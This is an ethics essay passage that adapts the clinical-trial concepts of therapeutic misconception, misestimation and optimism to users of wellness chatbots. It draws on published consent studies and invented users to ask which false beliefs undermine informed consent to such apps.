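Suppose expectation does produce some real improvement. To use invented numbers, let a user's true chance of feeling better because of the app be 8% plus one fifth of the chance she expects. A user who expects 10% is right, because 8 + 2 = 10. Stuart expects 60%, so his true chance is 8 + 12, or 20%. His optimism has made his chance twice hers, but he still overestimates it by 40 percentage points.

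A hope that partly fulfils itself is therefore still partly mistaken if it includes a prediction. Comparisons with other people are harder to judge. If most users think they have about a 10% chance of benefiting and Stuart thinks his chance is higher, he is right because he thinks so. But unless he knew that expectation had this effect, he had no good reason for his belief when he formed it, so it was unrealistic by Crites and Kodish's standard even though it came true.

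Users can also make the mistake of counting the effect of expectation twice. When a trial compares an app with a waiting list, the result already includes any improvement caused by users' expectations. If the 10 in 100 in Tess's notice came from such a trial, she has no reason to raise the figure because she is hopeful, unless she is more hopeful than the people in the trial were. If the trial gave its control group an equally convincing sham app, the figure would leave out most of the effect of expectation, and her hope might add something to it.

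Expecting a good result may also help by increasing effort. Bortolotti argues that optimistic beliefs can help people succeed by sustaining their motivation, whether or not the beliefs are realistic. A user who thinks an app will help is more likely to do its exercises on a bad evening. Bortolotti also reports the sceptics' reply that optimists respond badly to negative feedback and underestimate threats. The same user might still be doing the exercises six months later, when it should have been clear that they weren't working. *Neither an Optimist Nor a Pessimist Be*, a study of people's forecasts in general rather than of chatbots, reports that mistaken expectations lower well-being whether they are too high or too low.

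Effort does not require a false belief, though. Tess can do the exercises every evening because she hopes to be one of the ten, while still putting her chances at one in ten. If the benefit comes from doing the exercises, she can get it without misjudging her odds.

Being confident of avoiding harm can make the harm more likely. A user who is sure she could never become dependent on a chatbot has little reason to count the hours she spends on it or to notice that she has stopped phoning her friends. Her belief may still have been reasonable when she downloaded the app.

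## How can the three be told apart in a single user?

A user who says "There's a 70% chance this app will fix my anxiety" may mean several things. She may think the app helps 70 out of every 100 anxious people, which is a misestimation if the evidence suggests fewer. She may think it helps few people but will probably help her, which is unrealistic optimism unless she has a good reason. Or she may be using the number to express strong hope, in which case she has made no mistake. Her statement also doesn't reveal what she thinks the app is. If she believes it is treating her as a doctor would, she has a misconception whatever number she gives.

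### What patients mean by a percentage

Cancer researchers faced this problem because patients in early trials kept giving estimates of benefit far above the historical rates. Weinfurt, Seils and colleagues (2008) interviewed 45 such patients for *Expectations of benefit in early-phase clinical trials* and randomly assigned each patient one of three questions about the likelihood of benefit. One question was about how many people in a group would benefit, another was about the patient's own belief, and the third was vague. Patients given the belief question gave significantly higher answers than those given the other two.

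The interviewers also asked patients how they had arrived at their answers. Eleven of the 13 who put their chances above 70% mentioned a positive attitude, compared with only three of the 11 who put them below 50%. Weinfurt and colleagues concluded that patients with high expectations may be expressing optimism rather than reporting what they understood.

Sulmasy, Astrow and colleagues (2010), in *The culture of faith and hope*, looked more closely at the reasons given by what appear to be the same 45 patients. Many said they had been told that few people would benefit, and seemed to understand this, but still gave a high figure for their own chances. Some thought that positive thoughts and words would improve those chances, which Sulmasy and colleagues call "performative" optimism. This is a belief about their odds as well as a hope, and it may be false.

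Weinfurt, Seils and colleagues (2012) tested the wording in a larger experiment with 171 patients, reported in *Research participants' high expectations of benefit in early-phase oncology trials*. These were not the 171 patients whom Jansen and colleagues studied. The ASCO Post's *Patient Expectations of Benefit in Early-phase Trials* gives the questions. One group answered "How confident are you that the experimental therapy will control your cancer", on a scale from 0% to 100%. Another estimated how many of 100 people in the study would have their cancer controlled by the therapy. The remaining patients answered the confidence question, discussed their answer with the interviewer, and then answered the frequency question.

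Patients randomly assigned the confidence question gave an average answer of 64.4, while those assigned the frequency question averaged 43.1. Using only the confidence question would therefore have made the patients' misestimation look about 21 points larger. The frequency answers were still high, since tumours respond in roughly one phase I patient in eight. That comparison is rough because a third of these patients were in phase II trials, and a patient may count a tumour that stops growing as "controlled".

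The researchers had expected patients who expressed their confidence first to give a lower frequency afterwards. Their average was higher, at 51.6 compared with 43.1, although the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.06).

Patients who gave high frequencies tended to know less about research. So did those who expressed high confidence, but they also tended to be more optimistic in general and more spiritual. These correlations were all weak. They fit the idea that a frequency question mostly measures what people know, while a confidence question also reflects how they like to face the future.

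A percentage can also hide the fact that someone has no estimate. In the confidence group, 34% of patients answered exactly 50, and there was no such cluster in the other groups. Those patients may have meant that they had no idea. In *A study of motivations and expectations of patients*, Dolly, Kalaitzaki and colleagues (2016) asked new patients at an English phase I clinic what a trial would do to their tumours, and let them answer "do not know". Just over half did. If the researchers had insisted on a percentage, they might have counted many of these patients as misestimating.

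Even the word "expect" can be taken to mean "hope". *Cognitive interviews guide design of a new CAM patient expectations questionnaire*, a study from complementary and alternative medicine (CAM), quotes a patient who asked whether "expect" was another word for hope, because they were using it that way. Another patient said that "realistically expect" would make them focus on a realistic outcome.

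### The Therapeutic Misconception Scale

Better questions about odds still can't detect a misconception, since Moira gets the odds right. The main questionnaire for misconceptions comes from *Therapeutic misconception in research subjects*, by Appelbaum, Anatchkova and colleagues (2012). They asked 220 clinical trial participants at four US academic medical centres to rate 28 statements and describe their trial in an interview. They then used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding answers that go together, to cut the list to ten statements in three related groups. Each statement scores from 1 to 5, so totals run from 10 to 50, and a higher total means more misconception.

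Psychiatric News gives an example from each group of claims that participants rate. The claim about individualised care is that the study will fit the type and amount of treatment to each person's needs. The claim about benefit is that a researcher's most important task is to make sure the research helps participants. The claim about purpose is that the study exists to give every participant the best treatment available.

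Appelbaum and colleagues checked the scale against the interviews, in which 101 people (50.5%) showed evidence of a misconception. These people scored higher on average, but the two groups' scores overlapped a lot. A random participant with a misconception would score higher than a random participant without one about 68% of the time, compared with 50% if the scale were no better than chance. At the best cut-off, the scale correctly identified 72% of the people with a misconception and 61% of those without one.

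According to the interviews, about 65% of the people above that cut-off had a misconception. This figure would be lower in a group where misconceptions were rarer. Suppose that 10 in 100 chatbot users had one, and that a version of the scale for chatbots was as accurate as the original. It would flag about seven of those ten users, but also about 35 of the other 90, so only about one in six flagged users would have a misconception. Appelbaum and colleagues warn that the scale can show who is at risk of a misconception but cannot establish that a particular person has one.

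The scale also mixes misestimation with misconception. *Reducing therapeutic misconception* (Christopher, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2017), which used the scale to measure the effect of an educational video, lists three forms of the misconception. One is an unrealistic expectation of personal benefit based on a misunderstanding of research methods. Henderson and colleagues had deliberately left overestimated benefit out of their definition. Requiring a misunderstanding of research methods should exclude someone like Susan, who understood her trial and got only the odds wrong, but participants circle a number without giving their reasons, so their answers can't show whether they meet that requirement.

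Including the benefit group considerably raises the number of people counted as having a misconception. Of the 101 people who showed evidence of one in the validation interviews, 70 had a misconception about benefit, 49 about individualised care and 30 about purpose. Some had more than one. The last two groups cover at most 79 people, even if they don't overlap, so at least 22 people were counted because of their views on benefit alone. Some of them may have misunderstood what researchers are for, as the example about a researcher's most important task suggests, and others may have been more like Susan.

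A total score hides these differences. A participant who is neutral about all ten statements scores 30, and so does one who strongly agrees with five and strongly disagrees with the other five. The second participant has some firm misconceptions, but the first may have none.

Researchers would have to rewrite the statements for chatbot users, most of whom have never joined a study. *Giving samples or "getting checked"* serves as a precedent. It modelled two parts of a questionnaire on the scale to measure confusion between donating samples for research and having a medical check, and drew on earlier interviews and focus groups for the wording. The statements about individualised care would be the hardest to adapt to chatbots. Tess could truthfully agree that her app fits its replies to her, because it responds to what she types. Moira would agree too, but she would mean that it judges what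 she needs.

### What patients think the purpose question means

Pentz, White and colleagues (2012), in *Therapeutic Misconception, Misestimation and Optimism in Subjects Enrolled in Phase I Trials*, applied all three concepts to phase I patients and found a therapeutic misconception in 68%. A patient who says that the purpose of the trial is to help him may be explaining why he joined, but researchers had usually taken such statements as a sign of misconception.

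The team later asked 98 similar patients whether their trial was mostly meant to gain knowledge or to help them personally. They then asked whether the patients had taken that question to be about their own intentions or the official purpose of the study. Only 12 patients (12%) clearly thought the official purpose was to help them. Another 24 were unclear about what one or both questions meant. Even if all 24 had a misconception, the rate would be 37%, little more than half the earlier figure. The two studies used different patients, so the new questions may not explain the whole drop.

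A mailed survey shows how little a researcher can learn without such a follow-up. *Clinical features of Parkinson's disease patients are associated with therapeutic misconception* (Reijula, Pietilä and colleagues, 2017) is based on usable answers from 681 members of a Finnish patients' association. About 94% agreed that the essential goal of clinical trials is to find better treatment for future patients, but only 22% rejected the statement that trials usually aim primarily to find the best medication for the participants. The paper reports that nearly 80% believed this second statement, but that figure includes people who answered "cannot say". At least seven in ten respondents accepted the first statement without rejecting the second. Some of them may have thought that trials do both, as some of the experts at the 2005 workshop did, while others may just have been unsure.

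Chatbot users' statements could cause the same confusion. A woman who says "It's for my anxiety" may mean that she opened the app because of her anxiety, which she can hardly be wrong about, or that she thinks the company designed it for that purpose.

### A continuum instead of categories

In *Therapeutic Misperceptions in Early-Phase Cancer Trials*, Sisk and Kodish respond to such difficulties by proposing a continuum instead of separate categories. It runs from failures of understanding to failures of appreciation, and misconception, misestimation, optimism and unrealistic optimism are points along it.

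With the continuum, an interviewer no longer has to force a patient with several half-formed beliefs into one category. She also has to find out whether the patient never took in a fact (a failure of understanding) or took it in without applying it to himself (a failure of appreciation). Sisk and Kodish think these failures probably need different interventions. They add that little research exists on failures of appreciation, particularly on what to do when they persist. Heynemann and colleagues, who adapt the continuum, likewise expect good information to reduce failures of understanding, while failures of appreciation may remain.

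But a line has room for only one position per person, and people can fail in both ways or in neither, as patients did in *The Impact of Unrealistic Optimism on Informed Consent in Early-Phase Oncology Trials*. A position on the line also doesn't record which fact the person has wrong. Horng and Grady's categories do record this, so the two schemes work better together, as in this table for a user of the invented app:

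| | Has not taken in the fact | Knows the fact but does not apply it to herself |
|---|---|---|
| What the app is for | Thinks the notice describes a treatment | Can repeat the notice but thinks the app is treating her |
| How often the app helps | Thinks it helps 60 in 100 | Knows it helps 10 in 100 but, for no good reason, puts her own chance at 60% |

The table's rows are Horng and Grady's misconception and, broadly, their misestimation. Its columns are the two ends of Sisk and Kodish's continuum. Hope is not in the table because a person who only hopes is not mistaken about any fact.

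Losing the rows would matter if errors about different facts respond to different remedies, and there is some sign that they do. At the clinic Dolly and colleagues studied, the share of patients who knew they would have to come every week rose from 50% before their first consultation to 93% after it, but the share who expected their tumours to shrink barely changed, from 43% to 47%. However, the consultation was a general discussion of phase I trials, so the patients may not have heard the odds for any particular drug.

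### A short interview for chatbot users

The following interview is an untested illustration. Its wording is based on lessons from the cancer studies, and an interviewer could complete it in a few minutes.

1. What is this app for? Who would notice if you got worse, and who is responsible if it gives you bad advice?
2. Think of 100 people like you who use the app for two months. How many will feel clearly better who would not have without it? How many will feel worse because of it?
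3. What do you realistically think your own chances are? If they differ from your last answer, why?
4. What do you hope will happen? What will you do if it doesn't?

The user may answer "I don't know" to any question. When an answer is surprising, the interviewer asks how the user understood the question before deciding that the answer is wrong.

The opening questions are about the user's own case because the 25-year-old woman could explain randomisation well until the interviewer asked how her own pills would be chosen. The question about 100 people comes before the one about the user's own chances, in case talking about themselves first leads users to give a higher frequency, as it may have done in the 2012 experiment. Asking for a frequency follows Weinfurt's advice to doctors, in *Expert Point of View*, to tell patients the odds as a frequency and check their understanding with the same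 kind of question. The interview ends with the user's plans because Weinfurt also advised paying more attention to what patients do than to the expectations they state, since people can hope for the best while planning for the worst.

Moira, Stuart and Tess, who have all read the notice with its figures of 10 in 100 helped and 3 made worse, might answer like this:

| | Moira | Stuart | Tess |
|---|---|---|---|
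| Purpose and responsibility | "It's treating me. It'll notice if I get worse and change the treatment." | "It's a product. Nobody's keeping an eye on me." | "It's for general support. I'd have to notice myself." |
| Out of 100 similar users | 10 better, 3 worse | 60 better, none worse | 10 better, 3 worse |
| Own chance of benefit | 1 in 10: "Nothing has helped me much before." | 6 in 10: "Same as anybody." | 1 in 10: "I'm nothing special." |
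| Hope and plan | To sleep; "the app will tell me what to do next" | To cheer up; has no other plan | To be one of the ten; will see her doctor in two months if she isn't |
| Interpretation | Misconception | Misestimation | Optimism |

Moira would pass a test on what the notice says. Her mistake shows only when she is asked who would see that she was getting worse, and her plan confirms it, because she is leaving the next decision to the app.

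Stuart's answers need more checking. If he adds that 50 of the 100 would have felt better without the app, he misread the question and correctly credits the app with only ten recoveries. If he sticks to 60, he has either forgotten the notice or doesn't believe it. If he had instead said that the app helps 10 in 100 people but given himself six chances in ten, his misestimation would still be 50 points, but his mistake would be about how he compares with others. His reason for expecting to do better than them would then matter, though even a record of finishing every course he starts could hardly justify a figure six times the average.

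The woman who gave her app a 70% chance of fixing her anxiety could be a mixed case. Suppose she knows that the app is a commercial product and that it helps 10 in 100 people like her. When asked why her own figure is so much higher, she says, "You have to believe in it." If she then says 15% when asked what she realistically expects, she was mostly expressing hope. If she still says 70% because she thinks that believing in the app will make it work, she resembles the patients with performative optimism. In that case, the 70% is what she believes about her own chances, and it goes well beyond any evidence that expectation helps.

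Her plans can help show which it is, but they don't settle the question. If she has kept her place on a waiting list for therapy, she may not really be counting on the app, or she may have seen no reason to give up a free place. If she has given it up, she may be relying on the 70%, or she may have been unable to afford the therapy.

Another user might, like Mark, have both a misconception and a misestimation. This user says the app is monitoring his recovery and will make 60 in 100 people better. The interviewer can ask him to imagine that no person or part of the program is judging whether he improves, and then to estimate again. If his estimate drops to 15, most of his misestimation came from the misconception, and explaining what the app is may correct both. If he still says 60, the two errors are separate. His answer is only a guess about what he would think, so the interviewer should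 ask him again once he has accepted that no one is monitoring him.

The interview may change what people believe. A user who has never wondered who is responsible for the app's advice may realize, while answering, that nobody is checking on her. An interviewer should therefore write down her first answer as well as her last, because the first is better evidence of what she believed when she decided to use the app.

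## Which of the three undermines informed consent?

Suppose Moira, Stuart and Tess each tapped "Agree" before they first used their app. Whether a false belief undermined that agreement depends partly on what they agreed to, and much of what people do with a chatbot doesn't require consent.

Consent gives someone permission to do what would otherwise violate a person's rights. A surgeon needs it before cutting into a patient, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* notes that a doctor who goes ahead without it may face a claim for negligence or battery. The publisher of a sleep workbook doesn't need the reader's permission, because it does nothing to her. Similarly, a chatbot user types the messages and reads the replies herself.

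A chatbot company needs permission to keep and use the intimate things people type and, as Koko's critics argued, to experiment on its users. Risk is a harder case, because someone who takes up rock climbing accepts a risk without giving anyone permission to do anything. But if a company knows about a danger and its users don't, it can't claim they accepted that risk when one of them is harmed.

Even when a choice doesn't require consent, the person making it may be relying on a false belief and may have been badly misled. She would then have a good complaint, but it would be wrong to describe it as a lack of valid consent.

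### Clicking "Agree"

The American ethicists Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp distinguished two meanings of "informed consent" in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, a chapter of their 1986 book on the subject.

In one sense, informed consent is an autonomous authorisation. A person gives it if she substantially understands what she is agreeing to, is substantially free of other people's control, and intentionally authorises a professional to go ahead. A patient who merely obeys her doctor has not consented in this sense. Faden and Beauchamp compare her to a child who submits to a spanking from the school principal without giving permission for it. To authorise an act, a person must knowingly lend it her own authority and take on some responsibility for the result.

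In the other sense, consent is effective if it satisfies an institution's rules. Faden and Beauchamp imagine Carol, a 19-year-old who gives a kidney to her twin sister. Carol is well informed and has expected for years that she might face this decision. But nobody under 21 can consent to surgery in her state, so her consent is not effective even though she authorised the operation.

A user who taps "Agree" without reading is usually Carol's opposite. Her tap may satisfy the rules although she has authorised very little. Millum and Bromwich (2021) observe in *Informed Consent* that research consent forms often look like the terms and conditions that most people accept without a second glance. They think this format wrongly suggests that nobody expects people to understand what they sign.

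People can, however, authorise something without knowing the details. Faden and Beauchamp allow that a patient might hand every decision about her treatment to her doctor, and her consent to that arrangement would be genuine. A chatbot user might similarly think, "They can do what they like with it." Most people who skip the terms have probably not made even that decision. They assume the terms contain nothing surprising, so any permission they give does not cover terms that would surprise them.

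Some critics call informed consent a legal fiction, because the law treats anyone who gave valid consent as having chosen autonomously, whether or not she did. Faden and Beauchamp's distinction between the two senses avoids this problem by letting effective consent rest on rules alone, but *Why effective consent presupposes autonomous authorisation* argues that they are not independent, because the rules depend on real authorisation. If so, a record that the user tapped to consent is a weaker defence than a company may think. The standards below are attempts to determine when a false belief prevents real authorisation.

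### An error about the option or about one of its features

Horng and Grady rank misconception as worse than misestimation because people need to know that a trial is research to understand what they are choosing, whereas the chance of benefit is only one aspect of that option. Unlike Mark, Susan knew what she was choosing but misjudged how well it was likely to go. Horng and Grady add that the more a trial's procedures differ from ordinary care, the more fully participants should understand them.

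However, almost any feature can become part of the option if we describe the option differently. If a new chemotherapy has hearing loss as a side effect, a cellist might reasonably see the trial as "a treatment that will probably end my career" rather than "a trial of a new chemotherapy". Hearing loss is then central to the option. Heynemann and colleagues, who note that Horng and Grady's ranking is controversial, give the similar example of a violinist who grossly underestimates the risk of nerve damage to her fingertips. They write that her mistake matters even more if she could have had a routine treatment without that side effect. It would be odd to say that she understands her options better than a patient who knows about the nerve damage but thinks the trial exists to help him.

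A defender of the ranking could reply that we should settle the description in advance, and Millum and Bromwich suggest how. Consent changes what other people may do, so the person giving it has to understand exactly what she is permitting. In their example, Yusef says yes when Shannon asks to kiss him. This doesn't permit her to cut his hair, or to kiss him tomorrow without asking again. On this approach, the option includes the needle in the arm but not the drug's side effects.

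But this reply creates a problem for Horng and Grady, because it removes the purpose of the act, as well as its risks, from what a person must understand to consent. Millum and Bromwich point out that you can lend someone your car for an hour without knowing why she needs it. If consent doesn't require knowing the other person's purpose, a therapeutic misconception defeats it only when the person consenting is also wrong about what others will do. Mark may be wrong about that too, since he thinks his doctors will act in his best interests, but a schedule fixes his dose.

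### The size of the error and its importance

Horng and Grady judge a misestimation by how large it is and how much it matters to the person. The same test could apply to every error, including misconceptions. This would explain why they tolerate some misconceptions in trials that closely resemble ordinary care. A patient who mistakes such a trial for treatment is not far wrong about what will happen to her.

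But someone has to decide which errors are too large and which outcomes are important enough. *Presuming patient autonomy in the face of therapeutic misconception* warns that such assessments depend on the assessor's values and soon shift from whether the patient is choosing autonomously to whether she is choosing well. A doctor who would never join a phase I trial for a 5% chance of benefit will think Susan's 30% estimate was decisive, while one who would join for a 1% chance will think it hardly mattered. The article recommends presuming that patients are autonomous unless there is compelling evidence of a serious misunderstanding.

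One way to judge whether a misestimate matters is by the patient's own values, such as how much a cellist cares about his hearing. Another is by the alternatives. In an invented example, an app helps 10 in 100 people, a therapy group helps 30 in 100, and a woman will choose whichever she thinks is more likely to help her. If she puts the app at 25%, she overestimates it by 15 percentage points and still chooses the group. If she puts it at 35%, she overestimates it by 25 points and chooses the app, which gives her a 10% chance of being helped instead of 30%. Another woman, who can't get into any group, might put the app at 90% and do exactly what she would have done at 10%. We therefore can't tell much from the size of an error until we know what else the person could have chosen.

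### Deal breakers

This comes close to a simpler standard, on which only ignorance of a deal breaker defeats consent. A deal breaker is a fact that would have led the person to refuse had she known it. Mathews, Fins and Racine, in *The Therapeutic "Mis"conception* (2017), questioned the value judgements behind the idea of therapeutic misconception and called for revising it. *Beliefs, Hopes, and Deal Breakers in Research Consent* (2021), a reply to them, discusses deal breakers in consent to research.

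By this standard, it doesn't matter how large an error is or whether it concerns the purpose or the odds. If Moira would have used the app even if she had believed it was only a consumer product, her misconception leaves her consent intact. This may often be the case, since in clinical research people's misconception scores did not predict their willingness to enrol.

People can have odd deal breakers, however. A user might refuse to use an app if she knew that its founder supported a rival football team, but her consent hardly seems invalid just because nobody told her. In *Lies, Control, and Consent*, Bromwich and Millum (2018) discuss a related dispute with the philosopher Tom Dougherty about when deception invalidates consent. Their general answer is that consent fails when the person asking for it controls the decision by manipulating information. A company would do that if it lied about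 the founder's team to a user who had asked, but not if it had simply never thought of the matter.

Another worry is that someone who would have agreed anyway still hasn't given permission. A surgeon who operates on a sleeping patient without asking can't defend himself by showing that she would have said yes. One reply is that the patient never consented, while the deal-breaker standard is for people who consented under a false belief. I find this reply convincing for Stuart, who knew what he was signing up for and was wrong about the odds. It is less convincing for a user who tapped "Agree" with no idea that she was giving permission to use her conversations, because she is more like the sleeping patient.

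### Families who would decide the same way again

Researchers can look for deal breakers by asking people who now know more whether they would choose differently. For *The Primary Reasons People Participate in Maternal‐Fetal Phase I Clinical Trials*, Brown, Riddle and colleagues (2026) interviewed 11 people from eight couples who had joined one of two early trials of treatment before birth. In one trial, doctors gave fetuses with a severe inherited anaemia a transplant of their mothers' stem cells. That trial stopped enrolling early because the transplants did not seem to work. In the other, which is still running, doctors give fetuses with certain rare genetic disorders an enzyme they lack.

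Some parents had not foreseen what life would be like afterwards. Hao knew his daughter would need blood transfusions, but he hadn't imagined how hard it would be to watch staff look for a vein. He still thought he and his wife, Rose, would have made the same decision if they had known. Two years after giving birth, Madelaine said she hadn't known what the trial entailed but would go through it again. Rose didn't regret taking part either, although the transplant had failed, because otherwise they would always have wondered.

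These answers support the deal-breaker view in one respect. A parent can seriously misjudge what lies ahead and still regard the decision as her own. If we judged an error about years of hospital visits only by its size and importance, we might think it invalidated her consent.

But the interviews are weak evidence that knowing the truth would have made no difference. Every pregnancy ended in a live birth and no family had an adverse event. Everyone had already enrolled, so the interviews leave out anyone who learned of a deal breaker and declined. Six of the eight couples spoke to the researchers before the birth or within two years of it, and Brown and colleagues call for longer follow-up. They also note that people who commit to a plan tend to expect it to succeed. And it is hard for a parent to say she should have decided differently once her child has been born.

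Hao's mistake was also mostly about his daughter's disease and its standard treatment, which she would have needed even without the trial. These parents feared that their baby would die or be severely ill, so almost nothing could have been a deal breaker. A person with low mood who is choosing between an app, a workbook and a visit to the doctor has much less at stake, and a minor fact might change her mind.

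Hamid was a father in the enzyme trial whose daughter Laila had a bone marrow transplant elsewhere before he joined. By his account, a doctor told the family that 75–85% of patients survived, but he later learned that the figure covered only the first 20 to 30 days after leaving hospital. Laila died of complications at seven. Hamid was "very upset and angry", but Brown and colleagues don't report whether he would have refused the transplant had he known. His anger is understandable either way, but if he would still have agreed to the transplant, the deal-breaker standard can't account for it.

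### How little a person needs to understand

All these standards assume that people need to understand quite a lot. The philosopher Gopal Sreenivasan challenged this in *The Lancet* in 2003 and again in *Does Informed Consent to Research Require Comprehension?* (2007). In his view, research ethics treats an aspiration as a minimum requirement and wrongly makes investigators responsible for all of a participant's understanding. He argues that many ethical studies would have to stop if consent required participants to understand everything that researchers normally disclose.

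Millum and Bromwich describe a survey of US cancer patients who had joined trials. Of these patients, 29% wrongly believed that doctors had already proved the trial treatment to be the best for their type of cancer, and another 40% were unsure. If valid consent requires knowing that the treatment had not been proved best, more than two-thirds of the patients did not give valid consent.

Someone could accept that conclusion and say that much research lacks valid consent, so Sreenivasan needs a reason beyond what would be lost by stopping that research. *Understanding, interests and informed consent* (Bromwich, 2014) sets out his further argument. He holds that people need to understand risks and benefits so that they can protect their own interests. But if a trial is past phase I and an ethics committee has found that the expected benefits to the participant alone outweigh her risks, her interests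 are already protected. Her consent is then "perfectly valid" even if she misjudges the odds.

Bromwich replies that hardly any trials meet this condition, because even a comparison of two standard treatments usually adds blood tests, scans or biopsies that serve only the research. A few studies do meet it, such as those that just record how ordinary treatment turns out, but she argues that their participants really are receiving care aimed at their own good and so have no therapeutic misconception to excuse. Her first point is strong, but her second is less secure, because a participant could receive excellent care and still not understand that the study's defining purpose is to produce knowledge.

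Sreenivasan's argument barely applies to wellness chatbots in any case, because it depends on an independent committee having checked the balance of risk and benefit, and most users don't have that protection.

Millum and Bromwich reach a similar conclusion without relying on a committee. They imagine two researchers recruiting for a drug trial. The first knows of risks A and B, explains both, and adds that there may be others. The drug also has a risk C, which in this case nobody has discovered yet. The second researcher gives the same explanation, but she knows about C and doesn't mention it. Consent seems valid in the first case and invalid in the second, although both participants understand the same things. Something the second researcher did must therefore have made the consent invalid.

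In their view, researchers disclose information mainly to avoid illegitimately controlling a person's decision, which Bromwich and Millum (2013) had earlier called a form of fraud. A researcher must tell people whatever she knows, has reason to think is relevant to their decision, and judges they would reasonably expect to hear. Participants need to understand much less. They must know that someone is asking for their consent, how to give or refuse it, and what they would be permitting.

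Millum and Bromwich themselves raise the hardest case for this view. Billy has epilepsy that drugs don't control, and he is about to join an early trial of a brain implant. His doctor explains everything while Billy stares out of the window and asks no questions. He knows that surgeons will open his skull and put something inside, but he probably has no idea how dangerous it is. It seems wrong to enrol him, even though he appears to understand enough to consent.

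They agree that it may be wrong, but not because his consent is invalid. Researchers and clinicians also have a duty to help people make good decisions, and that duty grows with the stakes. This could explain how a panel of experts on tissue-storage research reacted to participants' mistakes. The panel had agreed on what participants must understand. When the experts learned that a third of potential participants still got something wrong after a second explanation, over 30% of the experts were unwilling to exclude people who had misunderstood particular items. The research carried little risk, so a mistake was unlikely to lead to a very bad decision.

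This reply works less well for chatbots. Billy's doctor has a duty of care because she is a doctor, but a company that sells a wellness app has not taken on a doctor's duties. If a user understands just enough to give permission, there may be no professional whose job is to deal with her other misunderstandings.

### Four users

The standards give different answers for different errors. Consider four users, all invented.

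Nadia tells a general assistant about her drinking. Like some participants in the privacy interviews, she believes that the company must keep her secrets as a therapist would, but the terms she accepted let it use her conversations for advertising.

Moira, as before, thinks that her app is treating her. Suppose she also believes that someone would phone her if she wrote about suicide.

Stuart thinks his app has a 60% chance of lifting his mood, but the actual chance is 10%. His doctor offers him a place in a therapy group that helps 30% of people, and he turns it down to try the app first.

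Tess knows what her app is and how rarely it helps, and hopes to be one of the ten.

| | Option or feature | Size and importance | Deal breaker | Millum and Bromwich |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia: confidentiality | Defeats consent | Defeats consent | Defeats it for anything she would have kept to herself | Defeats consent to the advertising |
| Moira: help in a crisis | Defeats consent | Defeats consent | Depends on whether she would have used the app anyway | Consent stands unless the company misled her |
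| Stuart: putting off therapy | Choice stands | Undermines his choice | Undermines his choice | Choice stands unless the company misled him |
| Tess: hope | Consent stands | Consent stands | Consent stands | Consent stands |

Nadia's consent fails most clearly. Even the least demanding standard requires her to know what she is permitting, and she doesn't know that she is letting the company use her words to sell things. Millum and Bromwich give the example of a nurse who asks to draw a patient's blood and then takes two pints. The nurse can't defend herself by saying that the patient agreed, because in a clinic everyone understands such a request to mean a small amount. Likewise, if a chatbot presents itself as a therapist and invites Nadia to tell it anything, she can reasonably assume that what she says is confidential. Her consent still has some value, because she did want the program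 to process her messages so that it could answer them.

The standards disagree most about Moira. She is wrong about what kind of help she has, and she could die as a result, even if the chance of a crisis is small. If she had believed the notice, she might well have used the app anyway, but she would also have told her sister how she was feeling and kept a helpline number by the phone. Her false belief may therefore do little to undermine her decision to use the app but seriously undermine her decision not to arrange anything else.

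Stuart has lost the most in expectation. He compared 60% with 30% and chose the app, but the correct comparison was 10% with 30%. His mistake lowered his chance of feeling better by 20 percentage points, at least until another place comes up. If Moira had received the same offer, she would have compared 10% with 30% and probably taken the place, despite her misconception. In this situation, misestimation is the more serious error.

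Yet probably no one needed Stuart's consent. Bromwich explains that someone who refuses a procedure because she misunderstands it may miss a benefit, but leaving her alone does not violate her rights. If she agrees because of a misunderstanding, however, somebody may do something to her that she never really permitted. Stuart turned down therapy, and the clinic was right not to treat him against his will. He lost out because of his mistake, but no one acted without valid permission.

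Horng and Grady's ranking therefore holds when a user gives a company permission to do something, as Nadia did, because knowing what she is permitting matters most then. The ranking can reverse when a user has to choose between a chatbot and something better, because that choice depends on the odds. Hope does not undermine consent by any of the standards. If Tess turned down the therapy group while knowing all the figures, she would be making a poor but autonomous choice.

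### When a misconception might be tolerable

Horng and Grady's exceptions for misconceptions that survive an honest attempt at correction help chatbot companies less than one might expect.

One exception is for trials that closely resemble ordinary care, because the patient would receive about the same care in the trial as outside it. A chatbot conversation may read much like a therapy session, but no one at Moira's app assesses her or checks her progress. Horng and Grady also list resemblance to care among the things that make a misconception more likely, so a chatbot's sounding like a therapist makes the mistake more likely and is no reason to think it harmless. The exception suits Jane better, because her therapist receives the chatbot's reports and telephones when something is wrong.

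Another exception applies when a person is very likely to benefit, or can't get the benefit elsewhere, especially if the risk is low. An app that helps 10 people in 100 does not offer a high chance of benefit. It may be low-risk for someone who is sleeping badly but dangerous for someone who is thinking of suicide, so the company can't claim the exception for all its users.

A user facing months on a waiting list has a better case, since the app may be the only help she can get for now. *Responses to Commentaries on "Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It"* makes a stronger argument of this kind for terminally ill patients. It argues that there is no clear line between research and last-resort treatment for people with no alternative, and that it is paternalistic to treat their view of a trial as an error for an ethics board to correct. This would be a good objection to keeping such people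 out of trials, but it gives little reason to withhold the truth from them, since telling them takes no option away. Horng and Grady also list having few other options as a factor that makes misconceptions more likely, so the users with the best claim to the exception are also the most likely to need correcting.

Stuart's misestimation doesn't qualify for an exception either, because it is large and was the main reason he turned down therapy. It would have mattered much less if he had joined the therapy group and used the app as well.

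### When the company caused the error

Moira read an accurate notice and didn't believe it. Another user might ask her app what would happen if she became suicidal, and the app might reply that a counsellor would call. Both women would then have the same false belief, and it would impair their understanding equally.

The source of the belief still matters. Faden and Beauchamp treat freedom from other people's control as a separate condition from understanding, and the second woman's consent may fail both conditions. For Millum and Bromwich, the source of the error can determine whether consent is valid. Moira's consent is valid because she knew what she was permitting and the company had told her the truth. The other woman's consent is invalid if the promise of a call persuaded her to use the app.

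In Millum and Bromwich's account, a researcher who hides a risk to avoid worrying people still takes control of a decision that belongs to them. A company that kept quiet about dependence to avoid alarming lonely users would be taking control of their decision in the same way.

A company can also control a decision by disclosing information in a form that it knows people won't take in. Millum and Bromwich compare this to a researcher explaining a trial's risks in English to someone they know speaks only Spanish. A company that puts the limits of confidentiality on page 14 of its terms, knowing that almost nobody reads that far, has not done much better. It knows about those limits, has good reason to think they matter to someone like Nadia, and can guess that she would expect to be told.

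*The Fair Transaction Model of Informed Consent* (2011), by Franklin Miller and Alan Wertheimer, goes further and rejects the idea that valid consent must be an autonomous authorisation. On their model, validity depends on whether the parties dealt with each other fairly. A company that had explained itself honestly could then rely on a user's agreement even if she had privately misunderstood. But it could not rely on an agreement obtained by letting its chatbot pose as a licensed therapist.

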